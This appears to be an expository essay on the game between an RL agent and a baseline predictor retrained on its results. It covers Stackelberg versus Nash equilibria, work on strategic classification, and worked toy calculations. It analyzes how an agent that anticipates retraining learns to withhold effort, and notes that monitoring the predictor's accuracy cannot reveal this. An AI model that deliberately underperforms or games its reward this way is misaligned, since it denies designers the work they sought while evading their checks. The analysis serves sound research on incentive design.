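# Who leads and who follows between a rewarded agent and its retrained baseline predictor

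## The agent, the baseline predictor and the question of who moves first

A designer who trains a machine-learning system by reinforcement learning has to decide what to reward. The reward can be the outcome itself, such as a profit, a test score or the share of bugs fixed. It can also be the outcome minus a prediction of it, so that the system earns a positive reward only by beating the prediction. The system that earns the reward is the *agent*, and the model that makes the prediction is the *baseline predictor*, or *baseline*. The *designer* writes the reward formula, decides when to retrain the predictor, and wants good outcomes.

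When the designer retrains the baseline on the agent's own results, a good performance today raises the prediction that the agent has to beat tomorrow. Under the same reward formula, an agent that ignores this effect may work at full effort while an agent that exploits it does nothing. Game theorists treat the difference as a question of who moves first. The agent moves second if it reacts to the current prediction, and first if it chooses its behavior by anticipating how the predictor will react.

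### Why subtract an expectation

An agent's raw outcome depends on both how well it worked and how hard its task was. Suppose a coding agent fixes 40 percent of the bugs in a badly documented program and 85 percent of the bugs in a tidy one, where the baseline predictions were 30 and 90 percent. A reward equal to the raw percentage favors the work on the tidy program. Subtracting the prediction from the outcome gives 10 points for the hard job and −5 for the easy one, which is closer to what a designer would want to encourage.

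Economists make the same case about luck. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), a popular account of the work of the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, traces it to a result that Holmström and Steven Shavell published independently in 1979. They showed that the best contract ties pay to anything that carries information about what the employee did. A manager's pay should therefore depend on the share prices of other firms, even though she has no influence on them. When a whole industry booms, her firm's share price rises too, and pay linked to that price alone rewards her for luck. Linking her pay to her firm's price relative to those of similar firms removes the effect of the boom.

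Firms do not reliably follow this advice. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) defined luck as observable shocks to performance beyond the chief executive's control, and found that pay responded as much to a lucky dollar as to any other dollar. The paper also repeats a warning from the economists Gibbons and Murphy that comparing a manager's firm with others can distort her incentives if she can affect the comparison group's average output. This warning applies well beyond executive pay, because a benchmark removes luck cleanly only if the party it measures cannot influence it.

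### How retraining ties the baseline to the agent

The number that a designer subtracts can come from several places. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses two at once. In one of its tasks, an attempt earns the amount by which it brings a model's validation loss below a fixed reference of 10, plus bonuses for reaching a target, minus a penalty for running time at a fitted rate. That rate depends on the loss reductions in the data, and the fit excludes the bonuses so that they cannot inflate the penalty per second. *SanSi* (2026) takes the number from the agent itself, by subtracting the probability that the model gave to its own answer. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore grows with the model's confidence. On average, the resulting gradient is proportional to that of half the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities,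 so the subtraction trains the model to state accurate ones.

A baseline predictor is usually a separate predictor that learns from the record of the agent's outcomes. Squared error is the natural training objective because the number that minimizes it over a set of observations is their average, as Cho (2025) shows in *Machine Learning*. With enough data, the predictor therefore gives the agent's average outcome on a given kind of task. Cho uses his predictor in the learning rule and leaves the reward unchanged, which has quite different consequences, but the fitting problem is the same. Because the agent changes during training, many of the older observations come from a policy that no longer exists, so a designer who wants an accurate baseline has to keep retraining the predictor on recent results.

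This creates a loop in which the agent's behavior supplies the data, the data set the prediction, the prediction enters the reward, and the reward shapes the behavior that supplies the next batch of data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the study of predictors whose deployment changes the data they predict, and describes the same cycle from the predictor's side. A model that was best for the old data is usually not best for the data that its deployment produces. Retraining fixes this for a while, and then the problem returns. *IncentRL* (2026) notes that a reward containing a learned predictor can change during training, but its analysis keeps the predictor fixed and so does not cover this case. Salespeople have long faced a version of the loop because, as *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* mentions, firms often pay bonuses for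 sales above a quota and adjust the quota to past sales.

### Leaders, followers and equilibria

A few terms from game theory make the loop easier to analyze.

- A *best response* is a player's best choice, given what the other player has chosen. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, give the example of spammers who face a filter that will stay in place for months: their best response is the email most likely to get past that filter.
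- A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices in which each player is already best-responding to the other. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), an institution's acceptance threshold and the applicants' efforts to clear it form a Nash equilibrium when no applicant would gain by a different effort and the institution, knowing those efforts, would keep its threshold.
- The *leader* chooses while counting on the other player's reaction, and the *follower* reacts to what the leader chose. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-hailing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then log back on; the drivers lead and the algorithm follows.
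- A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is the leader's best choice, given that the follower will respond optimally, together with that response. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), a player called Jury publishes a classifier, a player called Contestant alters its features whenever this turns a rejection into an acceptance at a cost below 2 (the value of being accepted), and Jury's equilibrium choice is the classifier that does best after those alterations.

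Leading depends less on clock time than the phrase "moving first" suggests. The drivers led even though the pricing algorithm was already running when they logged off, because they chose their action for the reaction it would set off. When the player is a trained system, "counting" need not involve a plan or a belief. It is enough that training has credited the agent's actions with their effect on later predictions, so that the agent behaves as if it had calculated the reaction.

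The Stackelberg and Nash equilibria can coincide. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* proves that, in its game, the institution's Stackelberg threshold is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. Kehrenberg and colleagues state, without restriction, that the leader's best choice and the follower's response to it form a Nash equilibrium. A very small game between an agent and its baseline shows that this is not true in general.

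### One reward formula, two solutions

The game is an illustration, simple enough to solve by hand, and comes from no paper. The agent chooses an effort x of zero or more. The outcome is

y = x + noise,

where the noise averages zero and has variance σ². Effort costs the agent x²/2, so that each additional unit costs more than the one before. (Quadratic costs are common in such models; *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a model of long-lived personal AI agents, uses one for hidden effort.) The reward is y − b, where b is the baseline's prediction, and the predictor minimizes the average of (y − b)²/2.

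The predictor's average loss is (x − b)²/2 + σ²/2. The second term comes from noise that no prediction can remove, and the first is zero when b = x, so the predictor's best response to any effort is to predict exactly that effort.

The agent's side depends on how b enters its choice. Take first an agent for which b is a fixed number. Its average payoff, net of the cost of effort, is

x − b − x²/2.

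One more unit of effort adds 1 to the reward and x to the cost, so the agent raises its effort until x = 1. The prediction b shifts the payoff up or down but does not change the best effort. Retraining then brings the prediction to b = 1. Each player now best-responds to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Now take an agent that counts on b moving to x. Putting x in the place of b gives a net payoff of

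x − x − x²/2 = −x²/2.

Effort now only lowers the agent's payoff, so the agent chooses x = 0 and the retrained prediction settles at b = 0. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the agent as leader. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the prediction stayed at 0, the agent could raise its effort to 1 and get 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 instead of 0. The agent stays at x = 0 only because retraining would cancel that gain.

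| After retraining | Agent takes b as fixed | Agent counts on b moving to x |
|---|---|---|
| Effort x | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction b | 1 | 0 |
| Average outcome, which goes to the designer | 1 | 0 |
| Predictor's average loss | σ²/2 | σ²/2 |
| Agent's average reward, y − b | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's payoff net of effort | −1/2 | 0 |

The predictor's loss is the same in both columns because the prediction matches the average outcome and only noise remains. A designer who monitors the baseline's accuracy therefore cannot tell which game the agent is playing. Testing for what Kehrenberg and colleagues call performative stability, which means that a model is the best one for the data its own deployment induces, does not help either, because both b = 1 and b = 0 pass. The agent's average reward is also the same, but the designer gets an outcome of 1 in one case and 0 in the other.

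In the example, the designer can see from the outcomes that an effort of 1 was worth making. This stops working once tasks differ in difficulty by an unknown amount, which was a main reason for having a predictor. Let the outcome be y = d + x + noise, where d measures how easy the task is. The predictor now learns the sum d + x. An average outcome of 1 could come from full effort on a task with d = 0 or from no effort on a task with d = 1, and the predictor's record looks the same in both cases. The designer subtracts the prediction to remove d, but after retraining on the agent's results, this also removes x.

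The agent does better as leader. If it takes b as fixed, it earns 1 at a cost of 1/2 while the prediction is still 0. After retraining, it puts in the same effort for an average reward of zero and is left with −1/2. A human employee in that position would resign or ask for a salary, but a fixed salary changes neither solution because it adds the same amount to the payoff at every level of effort. The outcome minus the cost of effort is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in the hard-working solution and 0 in the idle one, so the agent gains less from leading than the designer loses.

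### Optimizing against the baseline and through it

The first agent in the example is *optimizing against the baseline*, meaning that it raises outcomes while treating the prediction as fixed. The second is *optimizing through the baseline*, meaning that it chooses its behavior partly to influence what the baseline will predict later. The first follows the *partial derivative* of the reward with respect to effort, with b held fixed, which is 1. The second follows the *total derivative*, which includes the baseline's reaction and is 1 − 1 = 0. The cost of effort enters both calculations in the same way, so the first agent makes full effort and the second makes none only because the second takes b's reaction into account.

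*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *present* when some behavior would improve the learner's performance, and *hidden* when the learner nonetheless behaves as if the incentive did not exist. Over repeated rounds of retraining, both agents in the example have an incentive to hold back effort. It is hidden from the first agent, while the second acts on it. Krueger and colleagues warn that a change to the learning algorithm can reveal an incentive that the old algorithm hid. This would move a rewarded agent and its baseline from the left column of the table to the right without any edit to the reward formula, and the predictor's accuracy would not reveal the switch.

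### Two ways to lower a prediction

In the example, the agent lowers the prediction by changing the data the designer uses to retrain the predictor. Weak results go into the record, and the retrained predictor gives a lower figure for the same task.

An agent can also get a lower prediction from a model that never changes, by steering into situations where that model predicts poor results. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a family that buys books after learning that the number of books at home is an important feature in a model of students' success. The family wants a higher prediction, whereas a tutoring system rewarded for results above the prediction would benefit from a lower one. The system could increase its reward by seeking out capable pupils from homes with few books.

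The two channels need different remedies. Stopping retraining closes the first completely but doesn't affect the second, which works without retraining. The question of who leads and who follows applies only to the first channel, where the predictor learns in response to the agent.

Three literatures bear on this question. Strategic classification, which *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats as a special case of performative prediction, studies people who adapt to a classifier. In the standard model, the classifier leads, but Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order depends on how fast each side updates relative to the other. Actor-critic learning trains a policy alongside a predictor of its reward, and *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly assigns the roles of leader and follower to two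 networks within a reinforcement-learning agent. The oldest of the three literatures is the economics of performance targets, where Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modeled an enterprise that weighs the reward for better results now against the more ambitious targets those results will bring. If the target is treated as the baseline b, the enterprise is optimizing through its baseline.

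## How relative update speed sets the order of play

In the standard model of strategic classification, the classifier leads because people adjust to it immediately. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that in the usual formalism, the data reach a new steady state after an unspecified time. That time may be hours for drivers following a navigation app and years for loan applicants working out how a new model treats them.

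Zrnic and colleagues modeled how often each player updates and found that the one who updates more often ends up as the follower. A platform that retrains quickly enough therefore makes the people it classifies the leaders. For a rewarded agent and its baseline, the relative update speed is the number of times the designer retrains the predictor for each change in the agent's policy.

### Epochs and update frequencies

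The game has two players. The *decision-maker*, such as a bank or an email provider, chooses a model's parameters θ. The people it classifies choose how to change their features, and μ summarizes these changes across the population. Zrnic and colleagues call these people agents. *Classified agents* is a clearer name, since the rewarded agent is a different kind of player.

The decision-maker tries to minimize its average loss, L(μ, θ), and the classified agents try to minimize theirs, R(μ, θ). The decision-maker's best response to μ is θ̂(μ), and the agents' best response to θ is μ̂(θ). Neither player knows the other's loss function, so they cannot calculate an equilibrium in advance and have to find one through repeated play.

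An *epoch* is the period between two updates of the slower player. It begins with one update by that player, followed by τ updates by the faster player. The classified agents keep a fixed pace, while the decision-maker chooses its own. A *proactive* decision-maker updates more slowly than the classified agents, and a *reactive* one updates faster. If spammers revise their emails once a week, a provider that replaces its spam filter every few months is proactive, and one that retrains it every two hours is reactive, with τ equal to 84.

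All this assumes the decision-maker can tell how fast the other side adapts. Zrnic and colleagues consider this assumption realistic for large technology companies, which already monitor their data for shifts.

### What counts as rational at each speed

A spammer who faces a slow filter should choose the best response to it. If the filter is fast, the version that the spammer sees on Monday is replaced within hours, and the week's clicks depend on the filter that the provider trains on the spammer's new emails. The spammer should then choose the emails that lead to the most favorable retrained filter.

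Zrnic and colleagues express both cases through *regret*, the difference between a player's average loss and the loss of the best single choice in hindsight. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret shrinks to zero. For a proactive decision-maker, whose model θ stays in place while the classified agents make the choices μ₁ to μ_τ, the assumption is

(A1)  (1/τ) Σⱼ E[R(μⱼ, θ)] − min_μ R(μ, θ) → 0 as τ → ∞.

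In words, the classified agents eventually do as well, on average, as the best response to the model in front of them. For a reactive decision-maker, the classified agents make one choice μₜ in each of T epochs, and the decision-maker answers with the model f(μₜ). The assumption is then

(A2)  (1/T) Σₜ E[R(μₜ, f(μₜ))] − min_μ R(μ, f(μ)) → 0 as T → ∞,

for any response function f, whenever a strategy that achieves this exists. In words, the classified agents eventually do as well as the best choice they could have made, taking into account the model that each choice would have brought about.

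The two formulas differ only in the second argument of R. A1 compares choices while holding the model fixed, which in the running example is optimizing against the baseline. A2 changes the model along with the choice, which is optimizing through it. If R is convex in μ, ordinary gradient descent satisfies A1. A2 requires more, but Zrnic and colleagues note that various *bandit* algorithms, which learn only from the losses of the choices they try, can satisfy it if μ comes from a bounded set and R(μ, f(μ)) is Lipschitz, meaning it changes at no more than a fixed rate. They leave the classified agents' algorithm otherwise unspecified, so A2 is the only source of anticipation in the reactive case.

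### Why the faster player follows

With a reactive decision-maker, one epoch runs as follows.

1. The classified agents move to μ and stay there until the epoch ends.
2. The decision-maker retrains τ times on data that this same μ produces. Nothing else is moving, so this is an ordinary fitting problem, and the model approaches the best response θ̂(μ).
3. By the end of the epoch, the classified agents' loss is close to R(μ, θ̂(μ)). The model that was in place when they chose μ no longer affects it.
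4. When they next choose, they can compare different values of μ by these end-of-epoch losses. Minimizing R(μ, θ̂(μ)) is exactly the leader's problem in a Stackelberg game.

The decision-maker can't lead here because it replaces each model before the classified agents have responded to it. It never learns how they would react to a model it kept, so the best it can do is fit the current data. If the decision-maker is proactive, the same four steps apply with the roles exchanged.

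Steps 1 to 3 don't depend on the classified agents being rational. Zrnic and colleagues prove in a separate lemma that, however these agents make their choices, their total loss approaches what a leader would incur with the same choices as τ grows. Only step 4 requires A2. The slower player is in the leader's position because of its relative speed, and A2 is the further assumption that it uses that position well.

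### The convergence theorems

Theorem 3.1 covers the proactive decision-maker, which acts as leader and tries to minimize L(μ̂(θ), θ), its loss after the classified agents have adapted. It doesn't know how they adapt, so it cannot differentiate this function. Instead, in each epoch it adds a small random perturbation to its parameters, deploys the result, waits for the classified agents to adapt, and records the loss. It then steps against the direction of the perturbation, by an amount proportional to the loss. Averaged over many random directions, these steps descend a slightly smoothed version of the leader's loss.

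The theorem requires the leader's loss to be convex and Lipschitz in θ, and L to be bounded and Lipschitz in μ. The step size must be proportional to t^(−3/4) and the perturbation to T^(−1/4). The decision-maker's total excess loss over T epochs, compared with playing its equilibrium throughout, is then at most a constant times √d · T^(3/4), where d is the number of parameters, plus a term for the classified agents' distance from their best responses. If A1 holds and μ comes from a closed and bounded set, that term vanishes as τ goes to infinity. The rest of the bound, averaged per epoch, falls only as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many epochs.

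An infinite τ is not practical, and Theorem 3.4 removes the need for it in one case. Suppose the classified agents run gradient descent on R, starting each epoch where they ended the last. R must be smooth in μ, with a constant s that limits how fast its gradient changes. It must also satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with a constant γ, which means that the gradient is steep wherever the loss is well above its minimum. The best response μ̂(θ) must be Lipschitz in θ, and the step size η must be below 1/s. Under these conditions and those of Theorem 3.1, the decision-maker keeps the T^(3/4) rate with any fixed τ above

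log(s/γ) / log(1/(1 − γη)).

With the illustrative values s = 1, γ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, 45 updates per epoch are enough. The classified agents must carry their progress over from one epoch to the next. If they started afresh each time, a fixed τ would leave an error in every epoch, and the excess loss would grow in proportion to T.

Theorem 3.6 covers the reactive decision-maker, and so the case in which the classified agents lead. Its conditions are that

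- the decision-maker's model converges to θ̂(μ) within an epoch as τ grows, as gradient descent does in many settings;
- the classified agents satisfy A2, and their choices depend continuously on what happened before;
- μ comes from a closed and bounded set, and both players' leader losses are Lipschitz.

The classified agents' average loss then converges to the loss at their own Stackelberg equilibrium, and the decision-maker's average loss converges to the loss of a follower who best-responds there. The limit is taken first in τ and then in T. Zrnic and colleagues give no convergence rate for this case and no version with a finite τ, so the theorem does not specify how much faster the decision-maker has to be in practice.

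### When both sides prefer the agents to lead

A linear regression is the first of two examples in which both players do better when the classified agents lead. Before any manipulation, the features x₀ have mean zero and unit variance in every direction, and the outcome is y = x₀ᵀβ plus noise of variance σ². The decision-maker predicts xᵀθ and minimizes half the squared error. The classified agents want a high prediction and can shift their features by a vector μ of length at most B, which doesn't change y. Proposition 4.1 compares the two orders of play, and the comparison can be worked by hand with one feature, β = 1 and B = 2.

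For a shift m and a weight θ, the decision-maker's loss above the unavoidable σ²/2 is

(1 − θ)²/2 + (mθ)²/2.

The first term measures how much of the true relationship the model leaves out, and the second is the error that the shift introduces. The classified agents gain mθ, the amount by which the shift raises their average prediction.

If the decision-maker leads with a positive weight θ, the classified agents respond with the full shift m = 2, and the loss becomes (1 − θ)²/2 + 2θ². The derivative of the loss is zero when 5θ = 1, so the decision-maker sets θ = 0.2. The loss is then 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40, and the classified agents gain 2 × 0.2 = 0.40.

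If the classified agents lead with a shift m, the decision-maker's best response is to put weight θ = 1/(1 + m²) on the feature, and the classified agents gain m/(1 + m²). This gain peaks at m = 1, because beyond that point the drop in θ outweighs the larger shift. The classified agents therefore choose m = 1, half their budget, and gain 0.50. The decision-maker sets θ = 0.5, with a loss of 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25.

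| β = 1, B = 2 | Decision-maker leads | Classified agents lead |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of the feature, m | 2 | 1 |
| Weight on the feature, θ | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Decision-maker's loss above noise | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Classified agents' gain | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Both players prefer the second column because leading gives the classified agents a reason to manipulate less. At θ = 0.5, they could double their gain by moving to m = 2 if the weight stayed fixed. But retraining would lower the weight, so they hold back, as the idle agent does in the running example. Here the decision-maker benefits, since less manipulation makes the feature more informative. When B is at most 1, the classified agents use their whole budget whether they lead or follow, so both orders give the same result.

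The example depends on the regression having no intercept, a constant added to every prediction. Everyone shifts by the same amount, so an intercept of −mθ would remove the error, and the decision-maker could restore θ to 1. The order of play would then make no difference to its loss. A baseline that predicts an average outcome is itself an intercept, so it can fully cancel the rewarded agent's effort.

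Logistic regression, the second example, doesn't have this weakness to the same degree, because only people with a negative label manipulate their features, and a constant cannot undo a shift that affects only one group. Zrnic and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.2 that neither player does worse when the classified agents lead, whatever the distribution of the original data. The decision-maker's loss increases with μᵀθ, which the classified agents want to raise. When the decision-maker leads, they respond to any model with the shift that raises its loss most, whereas the shift it faces as a follower may be milder. The classified agents can't lose from leading either, because they could commit to the shift they would have made as followers, and the decision-maker would respond with the same model it would have chosen as leader.

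Neither argument covers all games. In zero-sum games, following is never worse than leading, but in other games a player may prefer either role. Zrnic and colleagues studied only linear and logistic regression with linear benefits for the classified agents, and they list finding general conditions as an open problem.

### The simulations

The experiments use artificial data and logistic regression. A fraction p of the labels is positive, and the features come from one normal distribution for positive labels and another for negative ones. Each setting has 100 samples and runs for 50,000 epochs under both orders of play.

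In the first setting, τ is 200 and people with negative labels can shift a single feature by at most B. With B = 2, both players had lower losses when the classified agents led, for p = 0.1 and p = 0.5. The gap disappeared at p = 0.9, where few people have a reason to manipulate. With B = 1, there was no gap at any p.

The second setting has two features, sets τ to 100, and replaces the hard limit on the shift with a penalty of (λ/2)‖μ‖². When the penalty was small (λ = 1), both players again did better if the classified agents led. The gap narrowed as λ and p rose, and disappeared at λ = 20 and p = 0.9. This setting rules out the hard limit as the cause of the result.

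In every run, the slower player used the derivative-free method from Theorem 3.1, while the faster player used ordinary gradient descent. The slower player thus learned from losses that already included the faster player's reaction, which is what a leader needs. The simulations confirm that such a player reaches the leader's equilibrium, but they don't test whether being slower is enough to make a player the leader.

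Zrnic and colleagues also report that, before the losses had converged, both players generally did better when the classified agents led, even where the two equilibria coincide. I would put less weight on that observation because part of the early difference may come from tuning. In the first setting, the initial step sizes were between 5 and 10 for a leading decision-maker and 0.02 for leading agents.

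### Later work on speed and leadership

 

Some recent papers, such as *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026), cite in one line the result that relative update speed sets the order of play. That summary is accurate for the model that Zrnic and colleagues analyzed, but other recent work complicates it as a general rule.

*Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (Xu, Yachbes and Zhang, 2026) gives a direct counterexample to "slower means leader". It simulates the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same action but disagree about which one. One player used a standard no-regret algorithm, and the other used a no-swap-regret algorithm, which has a stronger theoretical guarantee but divides what it learns among its possible actions, so it learned about half as fast in this two-action game. Over 100 simulations of 1,000 turns, the slower player averaged 0.36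 per turn and the faster one 0.70. When Xu and colleagues adjusted the learning rates to match, both averaged about 0.54.

Xu and colleagues' explanation is that both algorithms start by choosing at random, so the faster player settles on its favorite action first and the slower one, still undecided, adapts to it. They add that this would not happen if both players started strongly committed to their favorite actions. The result doesn't contradict Theorem 3.6, because the speeds differ by a factor of about two, whereas the theorem lets τ go to infinity. Both algorithms also measure regret with the opponent's moves taken as given, which does not satisfy A2. The result shows that a modest difference in speed can have the opposite effect to the theorem's, making the faster player the leader.

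Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, found that faster retraining can hurt the decision-maker. They modeled populations of lenders and loan applicants in which strategies with above-average payoffs spread. A parameter r sets how fast lenders adapt relative to applicants. Changing r doesn't move the model's steady states or affect their stability, but it changes which one the populations reach. As r rose from 1 to 5, the share of starting points that led to moderate lending standards and widespread faking grew from 30 to 52 percent. With the parameters used, a lender earns an average of 9.5 in that state and 17 in the alternative, where standards are strict.

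Couto and colleagues say that this does not entirely match Zrnic and colleagues' findings, and suggest that competition among many lenders may explain the difference. Another likely reason is that nobody in their model anticipates anything. Strategies spread according to current payoffs, so neither population acts as a leader in the sense of A2, and speed can only affect which of the existing steady states the populations reach.

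Regret may also be a poor standard of rationality in some settings, because it compares a player with the best single choice in hindsight, which makes sense only if the same choices are available every time. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification? (2025)* notes that in strategic classification the available changes depend on a person's current features, so results about learning agents in other repeated Stackelberg games don't carry over directly. Zrnic and colleagues avoid this problem by having the whole population choose μ from one fixed set.

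They also acknowledge that fixing the classified agents' pace limits their analysis. If both sides could choose their pace and both wanted to lead, each would try to be slower than the other, and the two might never interact.

### From classified agents to a rewarded agent

In the running example, the baseline's prediction b corresponds to the model's θ, and the agent's effort x corresponds to μ. If the designer retrains the baseline many times for each agent update, the predictor is reactive and the agent leads. The predictor is proactive if the designer leaves the baseline unchanged over many agent updates.

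Classified agents want a high prediction and alter their features while the true outcome stays the same, whereas the rewarded agent wants a low prediction and changes the outcome itself. Neither difference affects the speed result, because the theorems hold for any loss function R that meets their conditions, whichever part of the data μ changes.

The running example meets the conditions of Theorem 3.6 if effort has an upper limit and the predictor averages out the noise. The predictor's best response is b = x, which leaves the agent with a loss of x²/2. An agent that satisfies A2 and updates continuously therefore ends up at x = 0. A2 is hard to satisfy for an agent that learns by gradient steps, and without it the theorem does not imply this outcome.

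The theorem describes the limit of very frequent retraining. The following calculation, an illustration not taken from any paper, shows what can happen before that limit. Suppose each retraining closes a tenth of the gap between the prediction and the agent's average outcome. The agent chooses one level of effort and keeps it for τ rounds, with one retraining after each round, to maximize its average payoff over those rounds. An extra unit of effort then adds 1 to its reward in the first round, 0.9 in the second, 0.81 in the third, and so on. The effort it chooses equals the average of these numbers over the τ rounds.

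| Retrainings per agent update, τ | Gap remaining after the last retraining | Effort x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.20 |
| 200 | less than a billionth | 0.05 |

Effort falls gradually as retraining becomes more frequent. At τ = 200, the baseline has almost fully caught up by the end of the epoch, but the agent still makes a little effort because it also collects rewards in the early rounds. Zrnic and colleagues leave out these early rewards because they count only the loss at the end of each epoch.

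Both sides gain when the agents lead in the regression example, but this result does not extend to the designer in the running example. The decision-maker in the regression example cares only about accurate predictions, so it corresponds to the predictor, not the designer. It loses nothing of value when the leading agents hold back and manipulate less. The designer also cares about the outcome being predicted, which falls when the agents hold back because they put in less effort.

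The conclusion would be less bleak if part of the agent's effort went into inflating its measured outcome, for instance by making bugs look fixed, because the designer would lose nothing when the agent cut that part. But an agent that leads has the same reason to cut back on real work, and a designer who retrains often to keep the baseline accurate strengthens that reason.

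## Why a slow agent does not always lead

A slow agent gives the baseline time to catch up with each change in its behavior, which puts the agent in the leader's position, but it can still behave like a follower. If its training compares different levels of effort against the same prediction, the agent works at full effort however slowly it updates. It holds back only if its training compares payoffs that already include the baseline's reaction. Zrnic and colleagues assume such comparisons in condition A2 and say little about how an agent comes to make them.

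### The same result at every speed

Let ε be the agent's update speed relative to the baseline's, so that ε = 0.001 describes an agent a thousand times slower. In the running example, the agent's average payoff is x − b − x²/2, and the partial derivative with respect to effort is 1 − x. If the agent follows this derivative in small steps, and the predictor reduces its squared error in the same way, they change at the rates

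dx/dt = ε(1 − x) and db/dt = x − b.

The prediction b does not appear in the agent's equation, so effort approaches 1 and the prediction follows it. The value of ε affects only how long this takes. The pair ends at the Nash equilibrium even if the agent is a thousand times slower than the baseline.

An agent that follows the total derivative counts on b rising by one unit for each unit of effort, which takes 1 off its incentive. Its equation is

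dx/dt = −εx,

so effort approaches 0, the Stackelberg equilibrium, again for any ε.

Ordinary reinforcement learning usually estimates the partial derivative. A typical algorithm runs a batch of attempts that differ slightly in effort, scores each one against the current prediction, and makes the better-scoring behavior more likely. The prediction lowers every score in the batch by the same amount, so it cancels when the algorithm compares the scores. More effort still scores better than less, even if the designer has retrained the baseline a thousand times since the previous batch.

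To see the effect of the comparison, suppose the agent's effort and the prediction are both 0.5, and training tries efforts of 0.4 and 0.6.

| | Effort 0.4 | Effort 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of effort | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Payoff while b stays at 0.5 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Payoff once b has caught up | −0.08 | −0.18 |

Before the baseline is retrained, the higher effort has a payoff 0.10 above the lower one, so training on those payoffs raises the agent's effort. Once the baseline has caught up, the lower effort is better by the same amount, and training on the new payoffs lowers the agent's effort.

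An agent that settles at x = 1 never learns that it would be better off idle, because no batch compares full effort with idleness under the predictions that each would eventually produce.

### How many retrainings the payoff includes

Many agents will fall between these two extremes. In the following calculation, which is again an illustration, each retraining closes a fraction α of the gap between the prediction and the average outcome. Training credits an effort only with the payoff that comes after n retrainings. If the prediction started at b₀, that payoff is

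(1 − α)ⁿ(x − b₀) − x²/2.

One more unit of effort therefore adds (1 − α)ⁿ to the reward. This is the agent's *incentive share*, the fraction of an extra unit of outcome that it keeps after subtracting the rise in its baseline. The agent raises its effort until the marginal cost, x, equals this share.

With α = 0.1, the share and the agent's effort are both 0.90 after one retraining, 0.35 after ten and 0.005 after fifty. Effort was higher in the earlier calculation, which used the same α but also counted the rewards from the early rounds.

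Speed matters because a designer who retrains more often fits more retrainings between an effort and its payoff. Only those retrainings count toward n. When training scores a whole batch against one prediction, n is zero and the share stays at 1, no matter how many retrainings happen between batches.

### The zero-sum exception

In some games, slowness alone is enough to make a player lead. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, write the leader's total derivative as a sum of two terms. One is the partial derivative, and the other is the effect of the follower's reaction:

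total derivative = partial derivative + (effect of b on the payoff) × (effect of x on b).

For a reward of y − b, the reaction term is −1 × 1 = −1.

In a zero-sum game, the reaction term is zero once the follower has adapted, because the follower's loss is the leader's payoff. When the follower has minimized that loss, a small change in b no longer affects it. The partial and total derivatives are therefore equal at that point.

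This is an application of the *envelope theorem*, by which re-optimizing after a small change in circumstances has no first-order effect on the best achievable value. The theorem requires a smooth loss and a best response that is not at the edge of the allowed range.

In such a game, a slow player leads even if it ignores how the other will react. It must be slow because the two derivatives are equal only when the follower is at its best response. Fiez and colleagues discuss an example from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator tries to distinguish it from real data. One training method computes how the discriminator would respond over k update steps while the generator stays fixed. As k grows, the method's resting points coincide with those of a Stackelberg game that the generator leads.

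### A reward for being hard to predict

A *curiosity reward* pays an agent for a predictor's errors, to draw it toward things the predictor has not yet learned. In the running example, this means replacing y − b with (y − b)²/2. The average reward becomes

(x − b)²/2 + σ²/2,

which is exactly the loss that the predictor minimizes. Apart from the cost of effort, the game is now zero-sum. That cost does not involve b, so it doesn't affect the argument, and the calculation below leaves it out.

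Relative speed alone now changes the result. An agent that follows the partial derivative moves its effort away from the prediction at the rate ε(x − b), while the prediction moves toward it at the rate x − b. The gap x − b therefore changes at the rate (ε − 1)(x − b). If ε is above 1, the gap grows, and the agent keeps earning by moving faster than the predictor. If ε is below 1, the gap closes and the agent's average reward falls to σ²/2, which retraining cannot reduce.

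If the slow agent can also choose its surroundings, it gets the most reward where σ² is largest, because reward from anything the predictor can learn soon disappears and only reward from pure noise lasts. It therefore chooses the situation with the highest error *after* the predictor has adapted, as a leader would, even though nothing in its training represents the adaptation.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues found that a television showing random images slowed a curious agent's progress in a maze. A reward of y − b does not attract an agent to noise in this way, because the noise averages to zero.

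### Learning to lead by trial and error

An agent rewarded with y − b can lead only if it registers the baseline's reaction in some way. The way that requires the least knowledge is to try different efforts, keep each one through several retrainings, record the payoff at the end, and then favor the efforts with the best records. The agent needs no model of the predictor to do this.

The bandit methods that Zrnic and colleagues mention can learn in this way. Their convergence theorem for leading agents assumes, besides its technical conditions, that the game stays the same throughout. If the tasks became easier while the agent was trying a low effort level, it would wrongly attribute the improvement to the low effort.

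In the running example with α = 0.1, an agent at an effort of 0.5 has to wait for seven retrainings before less effort looks better than more, because the incentive share first falls below 0.5 at 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. The agent also has to average out noise. With σ = 1, it needs about 800 outcomes at each effort to reduce the standard error of a comparison to 0.05, which is half the payoff difference in the table above.

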